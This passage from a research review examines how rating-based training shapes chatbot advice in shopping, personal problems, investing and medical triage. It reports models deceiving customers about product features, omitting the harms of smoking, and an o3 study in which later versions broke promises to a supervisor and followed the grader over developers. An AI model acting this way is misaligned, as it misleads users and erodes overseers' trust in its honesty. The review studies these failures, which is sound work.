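The 28 per cent increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, so a signal from a very small share of messages changed the model's general manner. Unlike the simulated therapist, this model did not give bad advice to one identifiable group, as far as Han and colleagues looked.

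Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because these seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But returning is weak evidence that a user received good advice, since people are also more willing to return to a chatbot that flatters them. They also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

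### Rating advice after its consequences

Anyone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing the rater what happened next.

The main setting is an online shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution and must choose among three. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask about them. Under immediate feedback, the customer compares two such conversations and picks the more satisfactory one. Under hindsight feedback, the customer makes this comparison after a simulator has played out the purchase and revealed whether the chosen television has 8K resolution. For training, Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the simulator and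 produced 10,000 comparisons.

Liang and colleagues also scored the purchase itself. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

Llama-2-7B, trained on immediate ratings, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored an average of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained with hindsight instead, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but the purchase score rose to 0.18.

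The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant chatted with one version, using set questions and prepared answers, then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate measures how many wanted to return what they had bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
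|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The effects of training also carried over to other subjects. On a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.52 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.38 after training with immediate ratings.

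Simulating the consequences is faster than waiting for them and exposes nobody to harm. If the simulator is not given what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot also cannot improve its rating by distorting the forecast, even when the forecast is poor. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B still achieved a purchase score of 0.12 when it served as its own, less accurate simulator.

### What delay cannot repair

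A later rating reflects only the consequences of the choice someone made. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and wrongly ruled out every other option, including one with adjustable racks for $770. The dishwasher the customer bought met the requirement, so the outcome did not reveal that a cheaper one existed. With full hindsight, the rater also learns about the options not chosen, but that information is rarely available in practice.

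The delay must also be long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two ways of advising is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the whole future is worth at most 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but no more than 0.05 after 50.

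Measuring results too early can even reward harmful advice. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users who followed bad advice, such as trying smoking, enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and more users took the harmful action.

Rare harms are a problem however long feedback is delayed, because waiting for later results makes the rating of a rare case more accurate but does not make such cases appear more often.

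A simulator could be set to produce more rare cases, but it would also have to predict their outcomes correctly. That was easy in the shop example, because a television either has 8K resolution or lacks it. Suppose that one in a hundred patients with a common complaint has an emergency. If the chatbot reassured 100 such patients, an accurate simulator would show 99 recovering and one becoming seriously ill. A simulator that always gave the most likely outcome would show all 100 recovering, and an evaluator who saw those results would approve every reassurance. Keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulator would not prevent this error.

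Some people also never recognise that advice has harmed them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and a separate set that users had rated. They looked for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

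Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A delayed rating might have captured that regret. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs, and would presumably have rated the advice highly at any time. The study could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so it may have missed people who changed their minds later.

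Other recent work evaluates behaviour over a longer period but does not measure later outcomes. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a health coach and a simulated client together, while a language model judges the coach's behaviour throughout the interview. The coach outperformed carefully prompted leading models with several kinds of difficult client. This is evidence that the coach conducts better interviews, but it does not show whether clients would later smoke less or sleep better.

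### Following the grader

When an automatic grader supplies the reward, a model can score well by doing what the user wants or by working out what the grader checks. The two strategies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the strategies by changing what a model believed about its grader.

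The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Comparing the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

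Most of the tests concerned trivial coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between copies changed comparatively little during the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

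The team then used documents about honesty. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred, so the late version was usually following the grader's preference over its developer's. Its honesty in the second column depended on its belief that honesty would score well. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

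The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small and uncertain. The method may also overstate the grader's influence. When the team checked it on a model they had trained to please users, that model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model. A constant bias would also not explain a rise between early and late versions. Training on the documents also made the early version break fewer promises under both beliefs, so the percentages do not measure how often the model is dishonest in ordinary use.

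The result from Højmark and colleagues suggests another way a model could fail in rare cases, although they did not test advice. The model might recognise that someone needs an unusual answer and still give the usual one, because it has learned that the grader marks the usual answer as correct. Teaching it to recognise more rare cases would not help until someone corrected the grader.

Training on more varied cases might not help either. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Højmark and colleagues give a plausible reason: a model can earn reward in almost any task by working out what the grader scores highly.

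## Personal and investment advice that varies too little between people

A model can give everyone sensible-sounding advice and still give much the same advice to people with very different needs. Detecting this requires comparing replies to different people, since sampling many replies to one prompt would not reveal it. Two audits from 2026 made that comparison, one using personal problems posted on Reddit and the other using invented investors.

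### Five approaches to giving advice

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) assume that a good adviser comforts someone in crisis, challenges someone in denial and gives practical steps to someone with a logistical problem. They score each reply on two scales. The first, from −1 to 1, rates whether the reply is likely to feel confrontational, neutral or soothing. The second, from −2 to 2, rates whether it helps the reader see the situation realistically and make their own decision. Unfounded claims about other people score −2, hollow reassurance or bare orders −1, and purely practical help 0. Advice that deals with the reader's own circumstances and responsibilities scores 1 or 2.

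The two scores together put each reply into one of five approaches, which they call personas:

| Second scale | Confrontational | Neutral | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Challenger | Healer | Healer |
| Zero | Cynic | Technician | Enabler |
| Negative | Cynic | Enabler | Enabler |

The boundaries between the categories are rough. A soothing reply that contains only practical tips counts as an enabler's, and a healer's reply may be neutral in tone, although the paper calls such replies reassuring.

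The posts came from 13 Reddit forums on subjects such as depression, marriage, domestic violence and personal finance. Readers of one forum vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the team split that forum's posts by verdict, for a total of 14 contexts. The team compared the top-rated human comment on each of 1,280 posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models received the post and a short request for advice, without the forum's name. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored all the replies, and two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, scored them again.

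### Mostly healers

The table shows the share of replies that each judge put in the healer class. The effective number of approaches, which can be at most 5, is in brackets.

| Replies from | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human comments | 46.2% (3.87) | 13.8% (4.65) | 14.5% (4.37) |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% (1.01) | 78.8% (2.10) | 92.0% (1.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% (1.24) | 63.4% (2.82) | 75.3% (2.34) |
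| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% (1.45) | 55.4% (3.10) | 65.4% (2.78) |

By GPT-5.4-nano's classification, people changed their approach with the context. In the domestic violence forum, 26 per cent of top comments fell outside the healer class, compared with 93 per cent where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. For GPT-5.1, the share was at most 1.1 per cent in every context.

All three judges' scores showed that the models relied on the healer approach far more than people did and used a narrower mix of approaches. But only GPT-5.4-nano's scores showed the models to be almost uniform, and its scores for realism and agency are doubtful. When one of the researchers scored 427 replies by hand, GPT-5.4-nano gave the same score 73 per cent of the time for tone but only 47 per cent of the time for realism and agency. The other two judges' scores showed that Gemini 3 Pro challenged people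 constructively more often than the human commenters did. By Gemma's scores, it did so in 27 per cent of replies, compared with 22 per cent for the commenters.

The human comments are also a flawed model of good advice. GPT-5.4-nano classed 41 per cent of them as coming from an enabler or a cynic, so some of the variety that the chatbots lack is undesirable.

### The same test on Olmo 3

Kumar and colleagues also tested the successive stages of Olmo 3's Instruct line on 1,652 posts from Reddit and other advice sites. The table again gives the healer share and the effective number of approaches.

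| Stage | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% (3.73) | 4.4% (2.48) | 5.5% (2.72) |
| After SFT | 70.2% (2.35) | 27.0% (2.81) | 24.8% (2.79) |
| After DPO | 78.2% (2.10) | 43.0% (2.99) | 46.4% (3.01) |
| Final, after RLVR | 74.0% (2.33) | 37.2% (3.01) | 40.3% (3.05) |

Under every judge, the healer share rose at SFT and again at DPO, then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. How much of the rise came from preference training depends on the judge. With GPT-5.4-nano as judge, 43 of the 51 points gained by the end of DPO came at SFT, while with Qwen, slightly more of the gain came at DPO than at SFT.

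The loss of variety appears only when GPT-5.4-nano is the judge. The other judges classified most of the base model's replies as enabler, so by their labels the shift towards healing made the mix more even.

The base model was no better at adapting to people. Between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of its replies were constructive challenges, depending on the judge, and the final model's figures were almost the same. GPT-5.4-nano's labels also allow a comparison of the model's approach with the human commenter's on the same post. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the base model scored 0.07 and the final model 0.08. Post-training therefore did not destroy an ability to choose the right approach, at least not one that the base model used. It failed to teach one. (The base model needed a different prompt format, which may account for some of the differences between stages.)

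Asking again helped little. The team drew 64 replies per post from the final model and looked at 77 posts where the human commenter had been confrontational. The model produced a constructive challenge within six attempts on 8 per cent of these posts, and within 64 attempts on 21 per cent. When the prompt included hints derived from the human comment, the figure for 64 attempts rose to about 45 per cent. The model could therefore write more challenges than it normally did, but a user would not have the hints that drew them out.

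### Imitating people

One remedy is to train the model on human advice, as Kumar and colleagues did with 6,610 posts and their human replies. As measured by GPT-5.4-nano, the healer share fell from 74 to 22 per cent and the effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to 4.22, slightly above the human figure of 4.08.

By that measure the repair succeeded completely, but much of the new variety was bad advice. The model trained on human replies gave a cynical reply to 127 of 199 posts where a person had challenged the writer constructively. One post came from a man who takes fatty food away from his wife because her gallbladder was removed. The original model called his concern "commendable". The trained model told him he was in the wrong and added, "You need to work on your attitude."

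In a blinded study, 178 people with experience giving advice each rated six replies to each of four posts. The replies came from the original model, two versions of it with special prompts, and three models trained to imitate people. Two of those three also learned to write a plan or rationale first. The imitating models were rated worse than the original, although the team had predicted that imitation would improve the ratings. On seven-point scales, they scored about 1.9 to 2.0 points lower for tone, 1.5 to 1.6 lower for honesty about risks and responsibilities, and 1.1 to 1.2 higher for potential harm. Only about a quarter of the rankings placed an imitating model above the original, whether raters were judging what the person would want now or what would help in the longer term.

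The study recruited fewer people than planned and does not identify what went wrong. The training also damaged unrelated skills, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by 23 percentage points, so the problem may go beyond the approaches the model learned. But the ratings do rule out the effective number as a target, because a developer who tracked only that number would have shipped the worse adviser.

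The danger was greatest for vulnerable people. Gemma flagged 64 test posts whose writers might be at risk. It rated 3 per cent of the original model's replies to these posts as potentially harmful, compared with 27 per cent of replies from the model trained on human comments alone and 19 per cent of the human comments themselves.

### Learning the approach, then the quality

The best of the 13 training methods the team compared had two steps. In the first, the original model wrote six candidate replies to each post, three of them using a rationale reconstructed from the human comment. A judge chose the candidate whose approach was closest to the human one, and the model trained on 1,825 such replies, so it learned the approach from people but kept its own wording.

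The second step was outcome feedback. The model wrote eight replies to each post. Gemma, which did not see the human comment, scored them for tone, understanding of the situation, honesty, potential harm and unnecessary length. GRPO then made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The table averages the verdicts of Gemma and Qwen. A match means the model took the same approach as the human comment, or the constructive counterpart of that approach if the comment was an enabler's or a cynic's. Honesty is the change in rating from the original model.

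| Training | Matches the human approach | Pushback where needed | Pushback where not needed | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% | – |
| Imitating human replies | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% | −1.10 |
| Quality feedback only | 31.4% | 28.6% | 2.8% | +0.64 |
| Approach only | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% | +0.40 |
| Approach, then quality feedback | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% | +0.98 |

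Outcome feedback, even when used alone, made the model better at fitting its approach to the person, although the reward did not depend on the human comment. This is evidence against any general claim that such feedback makes advice uniform. The result was probably due mainly to what the judge rewarded. The judge was told that a good response is not always the warmest one, and honesty was one of the five criteria. Users often prefer agreement, so their ratings would reward different replies.

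The order of the steps probably matters because a reward can reinforce only what the model writes. The original model rarely challenged anyone in six attempts, so most groups of eight would have contained no challenge to reward. In one post, a driver had deliberately pulled out in front of a speeding car. After 50 steps of quality feedback alone, the model told the driver this was reasonable, and by the end it offered only mild criticism. The model that had first learned the approach was calling it a "risky and aggressive move" by step 150. These are single replies, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

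A second blinded study, with 159 different people, compared the original model with three trained ones. Raters ranked the two-step model above the original 49.5 per cent of the time when judging what the person would want now, and 56.3 per cent of the time when judging longer-term help. As with the shopping chatbots, measuring only immediate preference would not have shown the difference.

Raters also saw more potential harm in its advice, by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted a fall of 0.36. Kumar and colleagues do not establish why. Possible reasons include more unneeded pushback and invented details, which appeared after the first training step. For example, in reply to a parent whose son had recently overdosed, the model referred to "the recent loss", though nobody had died. In both studies, raters judged other people's problems and predicted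 what would help, so neither measured what happened to anyone who took the advice.

### Telling people apart and still treating them alike

The original model might have failed to challenge people because it could not tell who needed it. To test this, the team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just after it had read a post. The classifier identified 75 per cent of the posts where the target approach was a challenge, while the model's replies challenged the writer on only 5 per cent of them. Much of this information is in the words themselves, since a classifier that used only their initial representations scored 60 per cent across the three target approaches, compared with 65 per cent for the first classifier. The result therefore shows that posts that call for a challenge are not hard to identify, but it doesn't prove that the model uses this information.

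van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, found a similar gap in advice about relationships. He compared the top comments on 11,565 Reddit posts with replies from four low-cost models and counted words about leaving, such as "divorce", and about staying, such as "reconcile". On 891 posts, all four models put the situation in a harmful category when asked to classify it. Words about leaving still made up only 39 per cent of the relevant words in their advice, compared with 64 per cent in the top comments.

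The gap was widest on 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, where at least 70 per cent of the comments leaned towards leaving. The top comments scored 87 per cent and the models between 34 and 57. This selection exaggerates the gap because it picks posts where human comments favour leaving. Reddit's voting also favours decisive advice from strangers who have heard only one side. When told to write like a commenter on the forum, the models moved about 38 per cent of the way towards the human level of exit advice, so their caution is partly a default that a prompt can change. The study cannot separate the effect of safety training from the effects of pretraining data or other parts of post-training.

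Uniform reassurance would most plausibly fail people who are in the wrong and need to hear it, like the husband who controls his wife's food, and people in danger who describe their situation mildly. In one of van Nuenen's examples, a partner tracked the writer's location and restricted their friendships. The top commenter called this abuse and said to leave, while a model suggested an open conversation about how the behaviour felt. Following that suggestion might lead someone to stay longer or provoke the partner, but this is an inference, because nobody followed up with the writers. A high share of healer replies does not itself show that victims get poor advice, because such replies can include advice to leave, and most of the top human comments in the domestic violence forum were also healer replies.

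### One thousand invented investors

The usual legal standards for investment advice require a recommendation to suit the individual client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured which facts about a client changed the advice. They did not mark the advice right or wrong, because no client has a single correct portfolio.

The researchers generated 1,000 client profiles with details such as age, income, savings, debt, dependants, investment timeline and self-reported risk tolerance. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each characteristic and combines the characteristics almost independently. Age and savings rise together among real people, which makes it hard to tell which one an adviser is responding to, but the correlation between them in these profiles was 0.025.

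Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. For each type of asset, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate, a simpler statistical model that predicts the chatbot's allocation from the client's profile. If the surrogate predicts well, its weights indicate which client characteristics the chatbot responded to. The surrogate explained 88 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's allocation to equities (company shares and funds that hold them).

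To summarise the weights, they calculate a concentration index:

concentration = Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is characteristic j's share of the total weight. If five characteristics count equally, the index is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If risk tolerance has 88 per cent of the weight and four others have 3 per cent each, it is 0.78, which is also what Ross and Lo found for GPT-4o's equities. A characteristic with 55 per cent and three with 15 per cent each give 0.37. They call a high value, combined with accurate prediction, "heuristic collapse".

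The table shows how much of the weight in the equity decision fell on stated risk tolerance.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

Ross and Lo give a range of 57 to 88 per cent across most models, and GPT-5.4 and its Mini version fall just below that range on equities. These newer models evidently took more of the client's circumstances into account than GPT-4o did. Some of their other decisions also depended on sensible client characteristics. GPT-5.4's cash holdings depended most on the client's liquid assets, and its use of tax-advantaged accounts mainly on whether the client was saving for education.

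Web search cut the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash decisions from 82 to 42 per cent but left its bond decisions unchanged. The search had to be compulsory, because the models almost never searched when they had the choice.

Taking more facts into account did not make the portfolios differ more from one another. On a scale from 0 (no overlap between two clients' portfolios) to 1 (identical portfolios), GPT-4o averaged 0.26 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36, rising to 0.43 with search. A model can lower this score by switching between near-equivalent funds for no good reason, so more varied portfolios do not necessarily fit clients better.

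### Is it wrong to follow the client's stated preference?

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable, with larger models more sensitive to the investor's characteristics. But the profiles varied only in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and experience, and not in age, income or timeline, so the researchers could not have detected most of what Ross and Lo looked for. In an earlier paper on GPT-4 alone, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich found the model's portfolios rather insensitive to how long the client planned to invest.

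Ross and Lo object that willingness to take risks differs from the capacity to bear losses. People misjudge their willingness, often overestimating it when markets are rising, and their capacity depends on their savings, their timeline and how soon they will need the money. If a 63-year-old with modest savings calls herself an aggressive investor but needs the money in three years, an adviser who follows her stated preference puts most of her savings into equities, and she may have to sell after a crash. If an adviser follows the preference of a cautious 28-year-old with a secure income and buys few equities, the client could reach retirement with too little. Ross and Lo did not measure such losses, so these cases are inferences from the weights.

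The weights are also a weak guide to how a model treats rare clients. Suppose a model puts 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a client's portfolio into equities, depending on which of four equally common levels of risk tolerance the client has. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 clients will need their money within a year, and that the model correctly moves a fifth of their portfolios from equities into cash. That adjustment accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in equity allocations, so the surrogate would give it almost no weight, and the weights would be nearly the same for a model that ignored those 20 clients. A more direct test would be to change one fact in a profile and check how the recommendation changes.

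Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI Financial Advice*, asking about 950 Americans to write their own requests for advice and simulating what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers for life. The recommended share of equities fell with age after 45, consistent with standard theory, so the model's advice does depend on age in at least some realistic conversations. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) likewise found that GPT, Gemini and Llama models adjust their responses to age, wealth and experience, though to different degrees.

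The advice was worse after an unusual event. When simulated people lost their jobs, GPT-5.2 recommended sharp cuts in spending even if they had enough savings to avoid them. A more structured prompt with full financial details and a mention of planning over a lifetime reduced this problem. The advice also sometimes varied when it should not have. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or the equivalent for a woman to otherwise identical requests, the model recommended more equities to men. The label accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice given to men and women, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest.

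None of this shows that outcome feedback is the cause. Ross and Lo compared finished models, not stages of training, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ in many undisclosed ways. The rule that aggressive clients get equities and conservative clients get bonds is common in ordinary financial writing, so a model could have learned it in pretraining. SFT examples could have reinforced it, and so could raters who like to see their stated preferences respected.

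Feedback from satisfied clients may not correct advice that varies too little between people. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that users seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with an extroverted chatbot, and trusted it more, even though its advice was worse.

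## Emergency triage by health chatbots

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, tests more directly than investment advice whether a chatbot gives unusual cases the response they need. Doctors can often agree on whether a patient needs emergency care, while investment advice has no agreed correct answers. A chatbot under-triages when it advises less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triages when it advises more.

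OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies. According to the paper's supplement, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini with reasoning.

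### Sixty vignettes, two emergencies

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood test results and heart rate. They gave each of the 60 versions to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance.

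Three doctors on the team set the reference standard, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They worked independently and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table covers the half of the vignettes that had one correct level of urgency. The other half were borderline, and either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct.

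| Correct advice | Scenarios | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48% | – | 52% |

Accuracy was lowest at the two ends of the scale. Random errors would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because advice at either end can be wrong in only one direction.

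But the 48 per cent figure for emergencies comes from just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and DKA in 5 of 32, so the share not under-triaged was about 12 per cent for asthma and 84 per cent for DKA, which average to 48. One peer reviewer also pointed out that varying the 16 conditions hardly changed the advice, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 independent tests.

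The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, a raised carbon dioxide level suggested that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned such warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign, and usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

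During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy said that it struggled when "the danger is not immediately obvious". The better results on textbook cases fit that description, although the team ran the extra test more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version. Including these cases lowers the under-triage rate to 17 per cent across all six emergency scenarios, so the headline rate depends heavily on how many of the emergencies are textbook cases.

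For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice 66 per cent of the time when it had measurements and 5 per cent of the time when it did not. Sending someone with a minor complaint to a doctor does fairly little harm, and caution is reasonable when there are no measurements.

### When family or friends play symptoms down

In half the messages, the patient mentioned that family or friends had made light of the symptoms. Because of this, the share of recommendations in borderline cases that differed from the baseline advice rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an odds ratio of 11.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), using a statistical model that compares responses to the same vignette. Calculated from the raw totals, the odds ratio is only about 4.5.

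Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the remark seems mainly to have made the advice less stable rather than more reassuring. Almost all the changed recommendations for borderline emergencies were still acceptable. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was 13 per cent with the remark and 18 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives little evidence that sycophancy led ChatGPT Health to overlook clear emergencies that relatives had dismissed.

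### Letters, prose and natural messages

The test prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in March 2026 that patients do not use chatbots this way and that the format caused the failures.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) have since softened that conclusion. The October version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports two studies. The first used 17 new scenarios and five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy was 63.6 per cent under the restrictive format and 70.1 per cent with natural patient messages, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

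The asthma scenario showed the largest effect. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24 per cent of attempts when they had to choose a letter, but each recommended it in all 25 attempts when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models always recommended it in both formats.

The second study was a much closer replication. The team tested six models on the original 60 vignettes in four formats. Each vignette was presented in its original wording or a natural rewrite, and the models answered with a letter or in free text. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

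| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Natural | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Natural | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer hold that natural conversation "rescues" triage, because natural messages with free-text answers did worst in their later work. Their first study had changed several things at once. The natural condition removed both the system prompt and the answer format, and some of the patient messages left out measurements.

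The scoring explains much of the 50 per cent, because the four-level scale has no level for same-day care. The free-text answers that the judges scored as too relaxed for an emergency typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The judges put all of these answers at 24 to 48 hours. When the same models had to answer the same DKA message with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

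Across all vignettes, 60 per cent of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model had not been given, and 37 per cent included a question for the patient. A single-turn test scores these answers before the patient can reply.

The asthma patient without measurements remained a problem in every format. The six models recommended emergency care in only 7 of 42 responses. However, the doctor who audited the replication disagreed with the reference standard that the asthma vignettes required an emergency visit. In a small sample weighted towards difficult cases, this doctor's judgement fell within the accepted range less than half the time. Agreement among three doctors on one team may therefore overstate how settled the right answers are.

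The first study also found a more worrying effect when the vignette included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight responses to the DKA vignette without measurements, but in only one of eight when the remark was included. This result comes from one model and one vignette, but the effect is larger than any that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in clear cases.

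The replication cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score, because each format produced new answers. The team also tested the models directly, without ChatGPT Health's own instructions and safeguards. The fairest comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic version of each vignette. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies there, compared with 17 per cent for the six models.

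Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format effect inside three small open models. A simple classifier could identify the emergencies almost perfectly from the models' internal activity as they read the case, whichever format followed. The signal was weaker when the model chose a letter. Free text raised the accuracy of one Gemma model by 17 points and lowered that of a larger one by 10, so neither format is consistently better.

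### Would a conversation have helped?

OpenAI made a similar objection. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI added that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it while the company worked on its safety.

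Ramaswamy and colleagues had already defended the format during peer review. They needed identical prompts to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other conditions. They also argued that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so real users with vaguer messages would probably get no better advice. They acknowledged that forcing the model to answer with a letter hides hedged advice, but they did not try other prompts.

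UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* gives some support to their point about real users. It describes another study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misread the first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term.

Longer conversations do not necessarily improve triage either. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models growing portions of 475 conversations between nurses and patients. The models picked up relevant facts from later turns, yet the correct urgency level became less probable as the conversation went on. Their predictions clustered at middle levels of urgency. The nurses had already asked the questions, so the test does not show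 how well the models would have chosen their own. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark for patient-facing chatbots, is likewise based on the premise that a single snapshot cannot show whether a system updates its advice properly.

OpenAI's defence would be easy to check. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, letting the chatbot ask its questions, and scoring only the final recommendation.

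### Psychiatric emergencies

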